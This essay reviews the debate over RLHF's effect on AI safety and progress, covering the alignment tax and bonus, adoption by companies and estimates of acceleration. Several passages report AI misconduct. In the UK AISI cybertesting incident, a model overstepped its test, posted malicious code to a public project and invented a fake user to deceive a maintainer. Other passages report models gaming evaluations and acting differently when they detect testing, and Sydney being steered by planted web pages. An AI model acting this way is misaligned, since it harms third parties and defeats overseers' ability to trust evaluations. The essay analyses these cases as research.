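Christiano called the accusation of lip service "wrong and unhelpful", and said that many researchers considered Wentworth's own work useless. Christiano also described early conversations with the team behind WebGPT, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback to answer questions by searching the web. The team had asked whether the project's risks were significant, and Christiano believed they would probably have dropped it if the arguments for serious harm had been more convincing. Wentworth then apologized and withdrew the accusation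 about motives, but still thought RLHF made alignment harder.

Earlier in 2022, two other safety researchers, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, had proposed a general test for safety research that counts capability gains against the work.

### December 2022

By December it was clear that a chatbot trained with RLHF had become very popular, so comments made from then on are weaker evidence of what people had foreseen.

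In December 2022, Leike published an essay explaining his optimism about OpenAI's approach. In another essay that month, on alignment taxes, he took much the same position as OpenAI's August statement, so ChatGPT doesn't seem to have changed his view much.

On December 11, Christiano discussed the prospects for alignment with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. They talked mainly about future AI systems and said little about whether the year's results were good news, but they disagreed about how much companies would invest in safety. Christiano expected alignment to receive between 5 and 50 percent of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Alfour expected 1 to 5 percent, and thought some of this spending would be hard to tell from public relations. Alfour was also pessimistic about turning the money into useful research.

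Christiano expected companies to delay their work if AI began to look dangerous, by perhaps three to six months if the signs were subtle and by one to two years in a typical scenario that ended badly. Alfour doubted that companies would take warnings from laboratory experiments seriously.

Neither Alfour nor Christiano thought that RLHF would solve the hardest problems. Alfour worried that AI systems and their tools would together form a larger system that pursued goals nobody had chosen. Christiano agreed that RLHF would not help with that, and added that training with human evaluators might prevent failures only as long as people can still follow what a system is doing. Experiments with deliberately weak evaluators could then look reassuring even though a more capable system would fail. RLHF's success with InstructGPT does not rule this out, since people could judge most of the model's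 answers fairly easily.

Three days later, Buck Shlegeris, in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), argued that people were confusing several questions. Shlegeris worked at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies alignment, and gave different answers to different questions:

| Question | Shlegeris's answer |
|---|---|
| Would RLHF with unaided human judges make a powerful AI safe? | Probably not |
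| Will good alignment plans use some form of RLHF? | Very likely |
| Did the first papers on RLHF have value? | Some |
| Has RLHF done great harm by making AI easier to sell? | Unsure |
| Should safety researchers work on improving RLHF itself? | Usually not |
| Should they develop methods that build on RLHF? | Yes |

One fear about the alignment bonus is that if RLHF makes AI systems easier to sell, investment will increase and AGI will arrive sooner, leaving less time for alignment research. Shlegeris thought it "quite plausible" that RLHF had notably sped up AI progress, most obviously through the then-recent work on ChatGPT, and that this was probably bad. But he was less convinced than the typical LessWrong commenter that faster progress was bad at that point.

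Shlegeris also had doubts about improving RLHF because the same work that helped with safety might bring AGI closer. If developers could align a model with thousands of judgments instead of millions, for example, they could help with safety by using only their best labelers. Shlegeris therefore preferred that researchers do such work privately, or at least not promote it widely to attract funding, and didn't normally recommend funding it.

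Shlegeris nevertheless thought RLHF was probably safer than clever prompting. RLHF draws out more of what a model can already do, so developers can reach a given level of performance with a less capable model. By this reasoning, the smallest InstructGPT's win over the full-size GPT-3 is good news for safety, because a company that wants useful answers has less need of the larger model. Shlegeris also doubted that a boycott by safety researchers would have prevented models that only look aligned, since a small amount of RLHF can produce them.

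A commenter called davidad objected that Shlegeris had argued mainly for the uncontroversial answers and had not directly justified the most important claim, that safety methods built on RLHF are promising.

In another comment, davidad argued that RLHF is more likely to produce misleading answers than generating many answers and keeping the best. People tend to prefer an impressive made-up answer to an honest "I don't know". In ordinary text, an answer that looks well reasoned is at least somewhat more likely to be right, and choosing among a model's answers preserves this connection. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself to produce whatever looks good, which may break the connection.

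Shlegeris agreed about people's preferences but wasn't sure that reinforcement learning made the problem worse. In theory, the β penalty from the first section keeps the trained model tied to its starting point. Training should end with probabilities proportional to

π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y) / β)

so each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score.

Another commenter pointed out that this works well only if the preference model never makes a huge mistake. Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of a million ordinary sentences, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, or one bad sentence that the preference model mistakenly scores at 100,000. If people keep only sentences that score above 99, about 10,000 ordinary ones remain, and the chance of drawing the bad one is about 1 in 10,000. With reinforcement learning and β at 10, a sentence that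 scores 99 becomes about 134 times as likely as one that scores 50. But the bad sentence's weight is multiplied by e^10,000, so the trained model would write almost nothing else.

The example is extreme, and in practice developers can stop training early or limit the scores. davidad had not realized that InstructGPT's training penalized distance from the starting model, and felt "slightly better about RLHF now, but not much".

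### Written traces of the commercial argument

In January 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in a comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he had been telling people for two years, since well before ChatGPT, that RLHF was "pushing on commercialization bottlenecks", meaning it removed obstacles to selling language models. He added that some of these arguments had taken place online, but that he might be misremembering what Christiano had said in them. Christiano replied that he had always expected someone to develop RLHF eventually.

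The comments from before ChatGPT described above come close to this argument but do not quite make it. Cotra's reader mentioned dangerous capabilities, and Wentworth called RLHF capabilities work, but neither mentioned sales or investment. The commenter who wanted to leave RLHF to the companies mentioned their products, but concluded only that safety researchers could do something more useful.

Another possible trace is in *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment*, a LessWrong thread from late 2022. Outer alignment means giving an AI system a training goal that matches what people actually want. The original poster thought RLHF solved about 80 percent of the problem and couldn't understand why the community was "so divided". One critic answered that RLHF was just reinforcement learning with a person pressing the reward button, an idea people had discussed for over a decade. The critic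 granted that engineers had done real work to get it running on large models, but called the negative effects of that work "substantial and obvious".

The critic didn't explain what these effects were, and talked more about the quality of the feedback. When the critic claimed that labelers thought about each task for "like a few seconds", an OpenAI researcher replied that WebGPT's contractors had a 17-page manual and spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison. The critic corrected the claim to a few minutes. At least one reply links to a message that Anthropic posted on December 19, after ChatGPT's release, so the thread as a whole is not a reliable record of what people thought before the release.

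Shlegeris's post is better evidence that the commercial argument predates ChatGPT's success. He treated the argument as familiar only two weeks after ChatGPT's release, which would be surprising if nobody had made it before.

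## The argument that a bonus spreads safe methods

The hopeful view of the 2022 results relies on companies' self-interest. If a safety method also improves the product, companies will use it even if no law requires it and their managers care little about AI risk. In full, the argument has four premises:

1. Companies that compete with each other avoid safety methods that make their products worse.
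2. RLHF makes their products better.
3. Companies therefore adopt RLHF without anyone forcing them to.
4. RLHF makes models safer, or is a step toward methods that will.

Ouyang and colleagues wanted to remove the alignment tax because it gives people a reason to use models that are "unaligned but more capable" at the affected tasks. Bai and colleagues saw "little reason to deploy models that have not been finetuned for alignment", and hoped to convince people that AI systems could become "safer and more useful at the same time". Christiano gave the fullest defense of the last premise in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, where he justified his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020.

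### Whether companies avoid costly methods

OpenAI predicted that a high tax would prevent adoption, but Leike's example of image generators supports this only weakly. Companies do sometimes accept disadvantages for the sake of safety. OpenAI and Anthropic train their assistants to refuse dangerous requests, although refusals annoy some customers. Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that both companies had reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety, after a series of incidents with misaligned models. This is also a tax, because slower training delays the next product.

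Both companies employ many people who worry about AI risk, and they slowed down only after something had visibly gone wrong. A competitor without such employees or such a visible failure might behave just as OpenAI's researchers predicted. The safer claim is that a tax makes adoption less likely, which is all the argument needs. But if companies are reluctant to adopt methods with a tax, those are the methods that most need help, and RLHF's bonus does nothing directly to spread them.

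The evidence that RLHF improves products is better, at least for helpfulness. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, and Anthropic's large models scored higher on most tests after RLHF. The premise also doesn't depend on whether the training creates new abilities. OpenAI suggested that InstructGPT's training "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had, but customers who couldn't get those abilities out of GPT-3 will still pay for them.

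### How training on human feedback spread

OpenAI's customers could use an early InstructGPT, trained only on demonstrations, from January 2021. A year later OpenAI made its successors the default models, the first time it had applied its alignment research to a product. According to Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, his team refined RLHF on language models until it seemed ready for production, and some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products, eventually as a separate team under Ryan Lowe. Safety researchers themselves brought RLHF into the products, so OpenAI's adoption is weak evidence that a bonus spreads a method to people who don't already care about safety.

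Other developers followed over the next three years.

| Date | Developer | Model | Training on human judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Google | LaMDA | Supervised training, using ratings of single answers |
| March 2022 | DeepMind | GopherCite | RLHF, for answers backed by quotations |
| April 2022 | Anthropic | HH assistants | RLHF |
| September 2022 | DeepMind | Sparrow | RLHF, with written rules |
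| November 2022 | OpenAI | ChatGPT | RLHF |
| July 2023 | Meta | Llama 2 | RLHF, with separate preference models for helpfulness and safety |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | A final stage of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, as well as reasoning |

The models from Google, DeepMind and Anthropic were research projects at the time. A critic commenting on Christiano's essay wrote that Anthropic was the only other lab with its own RLHF pipeline when ChatGPT came out. The critic added that Anthropic hardly counted, because so many of its employees had come from OpenAI. DeepMind's two models make this an overstatement, but the critic was right that few companies had followed OpenAI.

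OpenAI's results had been public for ten months by then. If a published bonus were enough to spread a method quickly, more companies should have adopted RLHF in that time. Some may have started but not finished, since the first InstructGPT took OpenAI about nine months. The companies that appear later in the table look more like they were copying a popular chatbot than responding to a paper. Either way, they adopted RLHF because it was useful, as the argument predicts, but they seem to have needed to see a successful product first.

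Meta and DeepSeek are the best evidence for the premise, because neither company began as a safety project.

Commercial value can also slow the spread of what companies learn. Bai and colleagues wanted alignment researchers to share the human judgments they collect and to keep them separate from commercial data. They published their own helpfulness data and complained that doing so was not standard practice. They feared that alignment would become part of a company's competitive advantage, which could make the whole field less safe. A method with a bonus is especially prone to this problem, because the judgments that improve an assistant's behavior also help to sell it.

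### Whether companies adopted the safety

Ouyang and colleagues wrote in a footnote that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data, but to improve performance on a particular task rather than to advance alignment. A company could likewise adopt RLHF to improve performance, training for helpfulness and ignoring harm.

OpenAI's first product came fairly close to this. Its labelers had put helpfulness first during training, and the model, InstructGPT, usually obeyed harmful requests. To prevent harm, OpenAI instead reviewed customers' applications before they went live, provided filters for unsafe text and watched for misuse. On customers' prompts, InstructGPT was about as likely as GPT-3 to produce sexual or violent content, denigrate a protected group or encourage abuse, although both models did so rarely.

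A little algebra helps to separate the motives. Let u be what a company gains when RLHF makes its model more helpful, c the helpfulness that it gives up by also training for harmlessness, and b the benefit to the company of avoiding scandals, lawsuits and offended customers. Compared with selling the base model,

value of a helpful-only model = u

value of an HH model = u + b − c

The company does better with the HH model whenever b is greater than c, because the bonus u is in both lines and cancels out. If u is 10 and c is 3, a company with b at 5 gets 12 from the HH model and 10 from the helpful-only one, so it trains for harmlessness. If b is only 1, the HH model is worth 8, so the company sells the helpful-only model. Raising u to 100 would change neither decision.

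The bonus therefore gives companies a reason to train on human feedback, but whether they train for harmlessness depends on publicity, customers, the law and the developers' own convictions. The bonus could still help indirectly, because a company that has already hired labelers and built preference models for helpfulness can use the same people and code to collect judgments of harm, so harmlessness costs less to add. Llama 2 fits this account, since Meta trained one preference model for helpfulness and another for safety. Meta also let people download the base models, which had neither kind of training.

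### Christiano's case for the early work

When Christiano began, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought that training AI on human judgments was impractical because they were too expensive. So these researchers had little interest in the harder problems that worried him, such as how to train a system whose actions people can't evaluate. He set out to remove the practical objection. At first he considered using a program to generate the feedback, which would have shown that a model could learn from an affordable amount of it. Dario Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic, convinced him that real human feedback would be more persuasive.

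In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argues that researchers can't work productively on harder alignment problems until somebody has implemented the basic solutions. While models still fail at plain instructions, few people will care about a failure that might remain after RLHF. Once RLHF exists, researchers can look for that failure in a real system. The 2022 experiments partly support his argument, since Anthropic trained assistants to be harmless and learned from talking to them how easily that training makes them evasive.

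RLHF also shares components with more ambitious methods, most importantly a way to learn a reward from a judge whose time is expensive. Christiano, like Cotra, gives debate as an example. He also mentions recursive reward modeling, in which people judge a model's work with help from other models trained in a similar way. He thinks both could plausibly align systems somewhat more capable than people. Early work suggested that the components could be reused. Ouyang and colleagues point to an OpenAI project that used RLHF to summarize whole books, a task whose results are hard for people to judge directly. Anthropic's constitutional method also reused the preference model and the reinforcement learning.

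Christiano valued the practical experience too. He writes that Yudkowsky often dismisses alignment plans as too complicated to work, although some of them are not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. He thinks engineers can build complicated things in small steps, and he feared that a field that avoided anything useful for products would lack this skill when it came time to implement its own ideas.

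None of these benefits strictly requires a bonus. A method with a small tax would have taught researchers nearly as much, provided that someone paid for the work. A bonus adds money and users. Ouyang and colleagues were pleased to have tested alignment methods on real customers, who reveal what works and what doesn't. For years, the field had mostly produced theory and experiments on small artificial problems. They admitted that working on current models doesn't directly address problems that arise only in superhuman systems.

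Christiano doesn't count every improvement to RLHF as progress on alignment. He wants each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure. He also concedes that if training on human evaluations can't work at all for advanced AI, most of the benefits he lists are not real. In 2023 he didn't believe this, partly because nearly all the arguments for it concern systems beyond human level, and nobody knows how far beyond. He called it a completely open question whether models would learn to deceive their trainers despite simple precautions, and he thought the existing arguments might support a probability of 50 percent but not 90.

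### Alignment on the surface

Bai and colleagues had a "general concern" that their training made models aligned only "on the surface" and left harmful tendencies that would emerge in subtler situations. Some of their results gave some support to this concern. After RLHF, the models expressed more positive sentiment toward every racial and religious group, but that doesn't necessarily mean they favored some groups over others any less. The models' gender biases still closely followed those of the base models. The researchers had also measured mostly average behavior, and they considered looking for the worst cases a clear next step.

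In one of Bai and colleagues' sample conversations, someone asked for the origin of the word "gaol", an old spelling of "jail". The assistant confidently derived it from Old French "gaolie" and Medieval Latin "gaolium", whereas a professional writer had given "gayole" and "gabiola". Bai and colleagues thought most readers would struggle to spot the assistant's mistakes without a reference book. A crowdworker who doesn't look the word up may well reward the wrong answer, and training then reinforces making things up confidently. The researchers warned that human feedback no longer penalizes errors once they become subtle enough.

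They did not claim to have solved this. They wanted a simple, general technique that worked on current models and that later methods could improve on. They preferred this to fixing failures one by one, which they thought would treat only the visible symptoms and create "a false sense of security". Critics made much the same complaint about RLHF.

The concern has become harder to dismiss because newer models can often recognize when they are being tested. In a November 2026 lecture, Christiano said that AI systems already adjust their behavior to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Cotra also says it is hard to tell whether training simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report. An assistant could then pass every test and still be aligned only on the surface.

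### Whether RLHF covers up problems

If Wentworth was right that RLHF hides bad behavior and so removes the warning signs, its wide adoption would make the field less safe while making it look safer.

Christiano accepted in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that some behavior looks fine but is bad. But researchers can study models trained without RLHF. They can also use RLHF to create this problem deliberately, by training a model with weak judges and checking its answers with better ones. For instance, people with no medical training could choose between a model's answers about drug doses, and doctors could then check the winning answers. Each answer the doctors reject would be a realistic example of a model that has learned to give answers that look right. Christiano thought such examples would be much harder to produce without RLHF.

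He also doubted that leaving problems visible would force companies to solve them properly. He expected companies to try many other superficial fixes first, then adopt RLHF if they still had problems it could solve, by which time it would be easier to do. He thought the objection depended on "an unreasonably optimistic model" of how shallow problems push people toward deep solutions.

This is a good answer to the claim that RLHF takes the place of deeper work, but it is less convincing about false reassurance. A researcher who arranges for doctors to check the answers already suspects that something is wrong. A manager deciding whether to release a polite and capable assistant may not, and the adoption argument is about what such managers do. Christiano's answer also reduces the credit due to the early research, because if companies would have turned to RLHF eventually, safety researchers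 only made it spread sooner.

### The same method for harmful aims

The effect of RLHF on safety also depends on who chooses what to reward. Bai and colleagues pointed out that anyone who can train a model to be harmless can "flip the sign" and train a harmful one. In the RLHF formula, this means replacing the score r(x, y) with −r(x, y). Researchers training GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, on human preferences accidentally introduced a bug that reversed a sign, and the model learned to produce text with negative sentiment while still writing natural language.

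Bai and colleagues saw a "very legitimate concern" that people would use the method for censorship, fraud and misinformation. They also worried about ordinary products, if companies trained models to hold users' attention or persuade them. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which may not be what those people want. Such a model would be aligned with the customer and score well on the customer's measure of success.

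An advocate of the adoption argument can reply that any method for making AI do what its developer intends can also serve bad intentions, and that without such a method nobody could train a model to be harmless. This is true, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that the spread of RLHF gives more developers control over how their models behave. Whether this makes the models safer depends on what those developers want, and a commercial bonus encourages developers to adopt RLHF whatever their intentions.

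### Evidence from 2026

By 2026 the leading companies had trained several generations of assistants using human feedback and many newer methods. The safety of those assistants is an imprecise but useful test of the last premise.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the danger that misaligned models could do catastrophic harm. It claims that the models probably lack "strong covert capabilities", roughly the skill to act without people noticing, and that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. If RLHF and its successors had clearly made the models safe, an outside reviewer could rely on the second claim.

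Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), three reviewers at METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, guessed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was low, but chiefly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly lightweight and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, though the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

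METR had also agreed with Anthropic about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, in a 2025 review, again partly because the model's capabilities were limited. This sort of reassurance weakens as models become more capable. The 2026 review shows that more than four years of commercial adoption had not given these reviewers enough reason to trust the models' aims, but it doesn't show that the models are misaligned or that alignment training failed.

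A test by the UK AI Security Institute gave more direct evidence of misaligned behavior. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access but without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case, it posted malicious code to a public software project and invented a supportive user to win over the project's maintainer.

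Christiano used this case in Toronto in November 2026, when he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure", because it rewards a model for getting a high score and not for helping people. The incident fits that description, since the model treated people as obstacles to completing its task. But it can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because developers now also use much reinforcement learning with automatic scoring, which may encourage the same behavior without any human judge.

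The warning is consistent with what Christiano wrote in 2023. He already expected simple versions of RLHF to run into serious difficulties, and defended them as a starting point. He was excited about improving the feedback by combining human and AI judges. In an interview described in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he still expected better graders to help, but only for the next few generations of models. He didn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control, and the remaining hope was that AI systems would work out a solution themselves.

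## The argument that a bonus speeds the whole field

The commercial appeal that helps RLHF spread could also bring dangerous AI sooner. Base models were hard to sell because they often failed to follow customers' instructions, and RLHF fixed much of that problem. Better products attracted money and competitors, and the competitors spent the money on more powerful models. Any future models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe will therefore arrive earlier, when researchers know less about making them safe. Safety researchers are responsible for this only if RLHF, or something equally good, would have come noticeably later without them.

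Few people on either side deny that RLHF had some effect of this kind. They disagree about whether it amounted to days or months.

### A test for safety research

Hendrycks and Woodside warned in 2022 of capability externalities, which are gains in general AI ability that result from safety research. They designed a test to catch these gains before a method spreads. They proposed that a safety project should have to improve safety relative to general capabilities, and that researchers should show this by measuring both instead of trusting their intuitions.

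Hendrycks and Woodside illustrated the test with programs that recognize images. Some safety researchers want these programs to detect anomalies, meaning pictures unlike the ones they learned from. Programs that are more accurate on ordinary pictures also tend to be better at this, so a researcher could report progress on safety just by building a more accurate program. To pass the test, a method has to detect anomalies better than other programs of the same accuracy do. They added that accuracy alone wouldn't be enough, because on the existing trend even a perfectly accurate program would rank an anomaly as stranger than an ordinary picture only about 88 percent of the time.

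RLHF does badly on this test if helpfulness counts as a capability. Hendrycks and Woodside listed "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness" as general capabilities, and these are very nearly what InstructGPT's labelers rewarded. They also pointed out that people prefer smarter models, so a model trained on people's preferences learns what makes an answer good as well as what makes it safe. They thought safety researchers should instead teach models ethical principles, which contain less information about how to do useful tasks.

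Judged by academic tests alone, InstructGPT gained little general capability, since it lost points on reading and translation. But its safety gains were also mixed, because it followed harmful instructions more readily than GPT-3 did.

Anthropic's harmlessness training passes Hendrycks and Woodside's test much more easily. The helpful and harmless models were harder to provoke than the helpful-only models and somewhat less helpful, so safety rose while capability fell. By this standard, the alignment tax that OpenAI worked to remove is a good sign. Hendrycks and Woodside didn't want a tax for its own sake, because they too expected developers to avoid methods that make models worse. Under their test, the ideal method would have neither a tax nor a bonus.

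But the test largely leaves out the commercial argument. Hendrycks and Woodside acknowledged that a model people consider safe is easier to sell, so even pure safety research might make the dangers arrive sooner. They considered this effect very small compared with working on capabilities directly. They warned that anyone who worried too much about it would have to stop discussing AI risk altogether, because the discussion draws attention to AI. After ChatGPT's release, however, a defender of the test wrote that an alignment team's work on InstructGPT had made ChatGPT arrive "far earlier" and sent billions of dollars to projects aiming at AGI.

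Christiano replied that the test would rule out too much. Companies hesitate to use models that say false things or fail unpredictably, so research on honesty or reliability also makes AI more valuable if it works. He thought avoiding all such research would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays. He wanted estimates, even rough ones, and complained that people who worried about capability externalities hadn't produced any reasonable ones.

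### Ten billion dollars, in weeks

In a January 2023 comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He credited at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

Christiano at first found the figure "totally unreasonable", and doubted that ChatGPT's reception had raised even OpenAI's own valuation by that much. The disagreement shrank when Habryka explained that he meant investment in the whole industry. He put the 2023 total at $200 billion to $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest to spending inside firms such as Google and Microsoft. The extra money was then a modest share of the total:

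10 / 500 = 2%

10 / 200 = 5%

Christiano was "probably happy to agree" with an increase of that size.

The total may be too high. Another commenter doubted that four large companies could invest $50 billion each in one year. If they spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar of salary, each would have to hire about 55,000 people at $300,000, when their whole staffs numbered only 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed $50 billion for the large companies combined. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new companies would make the total $150 billion and ChatGPT's share nearly 7 percent.

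To turn money into time, suppose that a year's progress is proportional to the year's spending. An increase of 2 to 5 percent then buys between 1 and 2.6 extra weeks of progress. Christiano's guess for a one-year increase was lower, which makes sense if each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. He and Habryka gave these figures for how much sooner AGI, or powerful AI, would come:

| Cause | Whose estimate | Acceleration |
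|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5% more investment, for a single year | Christiano | Under 1 week |
| 2 to 5% more total investment | Christiano | 1 to 2 weeks |
| The release of ChatGPT, all things considered | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Christiano's own work from 2017 to 2020 | Christiano | A few days |

Habryka's figure was higher partly because he expected much of the new money to go straight into building AGI. He guessed that it would therefore speed AGI up three to five times as much as other spending on AI, which would change the result of the crude calculation above to roughly 3 to 13 weeks. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race between companies far more than the investment figures suggest. He later raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by 50 percent, after UBS analysts estimated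 that it had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any earlier consumer application.

Christiano's "few days" answers a much narrower question. In a footnote added long after he published the essay, he guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those four years. Four years is 1,461 days, so 0.2 percent is about 3 days and 0.5 percent about 7. That matches his "few days", but the percentage is only an impression, like his guess that he was among the top 100 people speeding up AI but not the top 10. It also leaves out his colleagues and the two years after he left, when OpenAI turned RLHF into a popular product.

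None of these figures is an estimate for RLHF research as a whole. That would take two more quantities:

acceleration from RLHF research = T × s × c

Here T is the acceleration from ChatGPT, s is the share of T that depended on using RLHF instead of the next-best method, and c is the share of that portion that nobody else would have supplied in time.

Habryka's T is 8 to 16 weeks and his s is at least a half, so if nobody else would have developed RLHF (c = 1), the research sped up the field by at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano gave no number for s but thought the next-best method was nearly as good. If s were a tenth, his estimate of 1 to 4 weeks would fall to about 1 to 3 days, even before allowing for c. On these assumptions, their estimates differ by a factor of about five for ChatGPT's effect and more than twenty for RLHF's, so most of their dispute is about what would have happened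 without RLHF.

### Supervised training and the case of Sydney

Christiano's case for a small s relies on how little RLHF seemed to improve text-davinci-003 over the supervised text-davinci-002. It gets some support from a commenter who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year and noticed a large jump in quality from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002, but a much less obvious one from there to text-davinci-003.

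Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the first of these jumps, because OpenAI built both newer models on GPT-3.5, a better base model. Another commenter, however, had tried to get interesting dialogue out of text-davinci-002, with poor results, and found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. ChatGPT's free, simple chat page could explain some of the excitement without RLHF, as could its apparently longer memory within a conversation.

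Text-davinci-002 is also an imperfect example of a model trained without human feedback, because OpenAI seems to have trained it partly on answers that its models had written and human reviewers had rated highly. Like RLHF, this method depends on people judging a model's output, and commenters disagreed about whether it also counts as reinforcement learning.

Both methods seem to have come out of the same alignment research. If safety researchers had stayed away from human feedback, OpenAI might have lacked text-davinci-002 as well as text-davinci-003. In that case, comparing the two models understates how much the researchers contributed to speeding up the field.

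John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, discussed the alternative in a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He doubted that a single round of training on human-written dialogues would have been enough, because such writing is hard for a model to imitate perfectly. He thought developers would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers, which is "a bit more like RL". That could have got them "pretty close", he thought, though it would have taken real work.

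Schulman also gave some credit to the chat format. Labelers had found it confusing to judge whether a model had completed a text helpfully, but they had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should behave. Their judgments and the model's personality both became more consistent. This would presumably have helped supervised training as well.

In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine Bing. The chatbot, also known as Sydney, soon became notorious for unhinged and aggressive replies. Habryka saw it as something like a natural experiment. Another writer had guessed that Microsoft used supervised training on chat transcripts and no RLHF. If so, Habryka argued, Sydney showed what the next-best method after RLHF could achieve, and the result was "economically unviable".

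This was a guess about Microsoft's methods, and even if it was right, Microsoft may have trained Sydney badly. One commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and the early version of Google's LaMDA, which also lacked RLHF, did not. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages there to steer its behavior. ChatGPT had no web search at the time, so it didn't face this kind of attack.

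Sydney does expose a weakness in comparisons of average quality. A commenter suggested that supervised training and RLHF might be about equally good at producing good answers but differ more in how well they prevent bad ones. Another commenter replied that a user who asks for five drafts and picks the best hardly cares about the worst. But a large company deciding whether to release a chatbot may care almost entirely about its worst answers, and the comparison of text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 provides almost no information about those.

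In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, sides with Habryka. Ngo states as fact that Sydney had no RLHF, though nobody established this in 2023. His stronger evidence is that OpenAI's labelers preferred the smallest InstructGPT even to the full-size supervised model. He accepts that the training may have fitted InstructGPT too closely to its labelers' tastes, though OpenAI's check with new labelers gives some reason to doubt this.

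The evidence suggests that OpenAI could have built a decent chatbot without reinforcement learning, but with more effort and perhaps somewhat later. That would make s smaller than Habryka thought and larger than Christiano did. If safety researchers were also responsible for the supervised alternative, s should be larger still.

### Whether someone else would have built it

In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that his team had worked on RLHF before it was commercially important, and that others would have taken it up once it became so. His main example was Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who turned to language models after GPT-3 and who, Christiano wrote, would "pretty obviously do this or something else equally good".

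Habryka found the example unimpressive because concern for safety had motivated Schulman as well. Habryka thought Schulman would not have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted this because Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Ngo's recollections of OpenAI lend some support to both of them. Schulman had co-written an early paper on AI safety problems, but mostly worked on reinforcement learning in general. In 2021 he presented WebGPT as an alignment project, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest, which persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to join. ChatGPT grew directly out of that project, and one member of the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

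Habryka asked for an RLHF team at another company that did not trace back to Christiano or people close to him. Such a team is hard to find before ChatGPT. Anthropic doesn't qualify because it had many former OpenAI employees. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow looks more independent, but Geoffrey Irving, who led the work on it, had earlier led OpenAI's first project to train language models with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had expected the method to fail because "just using RL seemed too easy". According to Ngo, Hassabis later reflected that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot".

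This weakens the claim that RLHF was inevitable, but it doesn't show that the wait would have been long. Google already had the chatbots Meena and LaMDA, although Schulman recalled them as better suited to fun than to practical work. Any company that tried to sell a base model as good as GPT-3.5 would have run into the problem that InstructGPT solved and had a strong financial reason to solve it.

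Useful ideas can still go unused for some time. Ngo reports that an independent researcher called Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, more than a year before it became mainstream. As Ngo understands it, Janus avoided publicizing the technique for fear of speeding up AI. Other people later found it anyway. If RLHF had followed the same course, someone else would have developed it, as Christiano argues, but safety researchers would still have brought it forward by about a year. That wouldn't mean they had brought AGI forward by a year, because chips, data and base models would have kept improving in the meantime.

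Christiano conceded that the early start had been less valuable than he hoped. He had underestimated, by a factor of about a hundred, how large models would need to be before methods that build on RLHF, such as debate, became interesting. Most of the follow-up work did not go well even with GPT-3. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for other people to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches that work at smaller scale. He called this the most compelling argument against the impact of his work.

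### Dividing the credit

Part of the exchange was about how to divide responsibility for an event with many causes. Christiano listed several besides ChatGPT: OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to invest in it, Google's early decision not to scale up its language models aggressively, and the surprising success of the transformer, the network design behind these models. He thought if each got as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the effects would add up to vastly more than the actual variation in AI investment.

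Habryka tried to show that a product like ChatGPT could affect annual investment. He supposed that investment could vary by about 50 percent, and that half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. On those assumptions, $50 billion to $125 billion depended on products, and ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8 to 20 percent of that.

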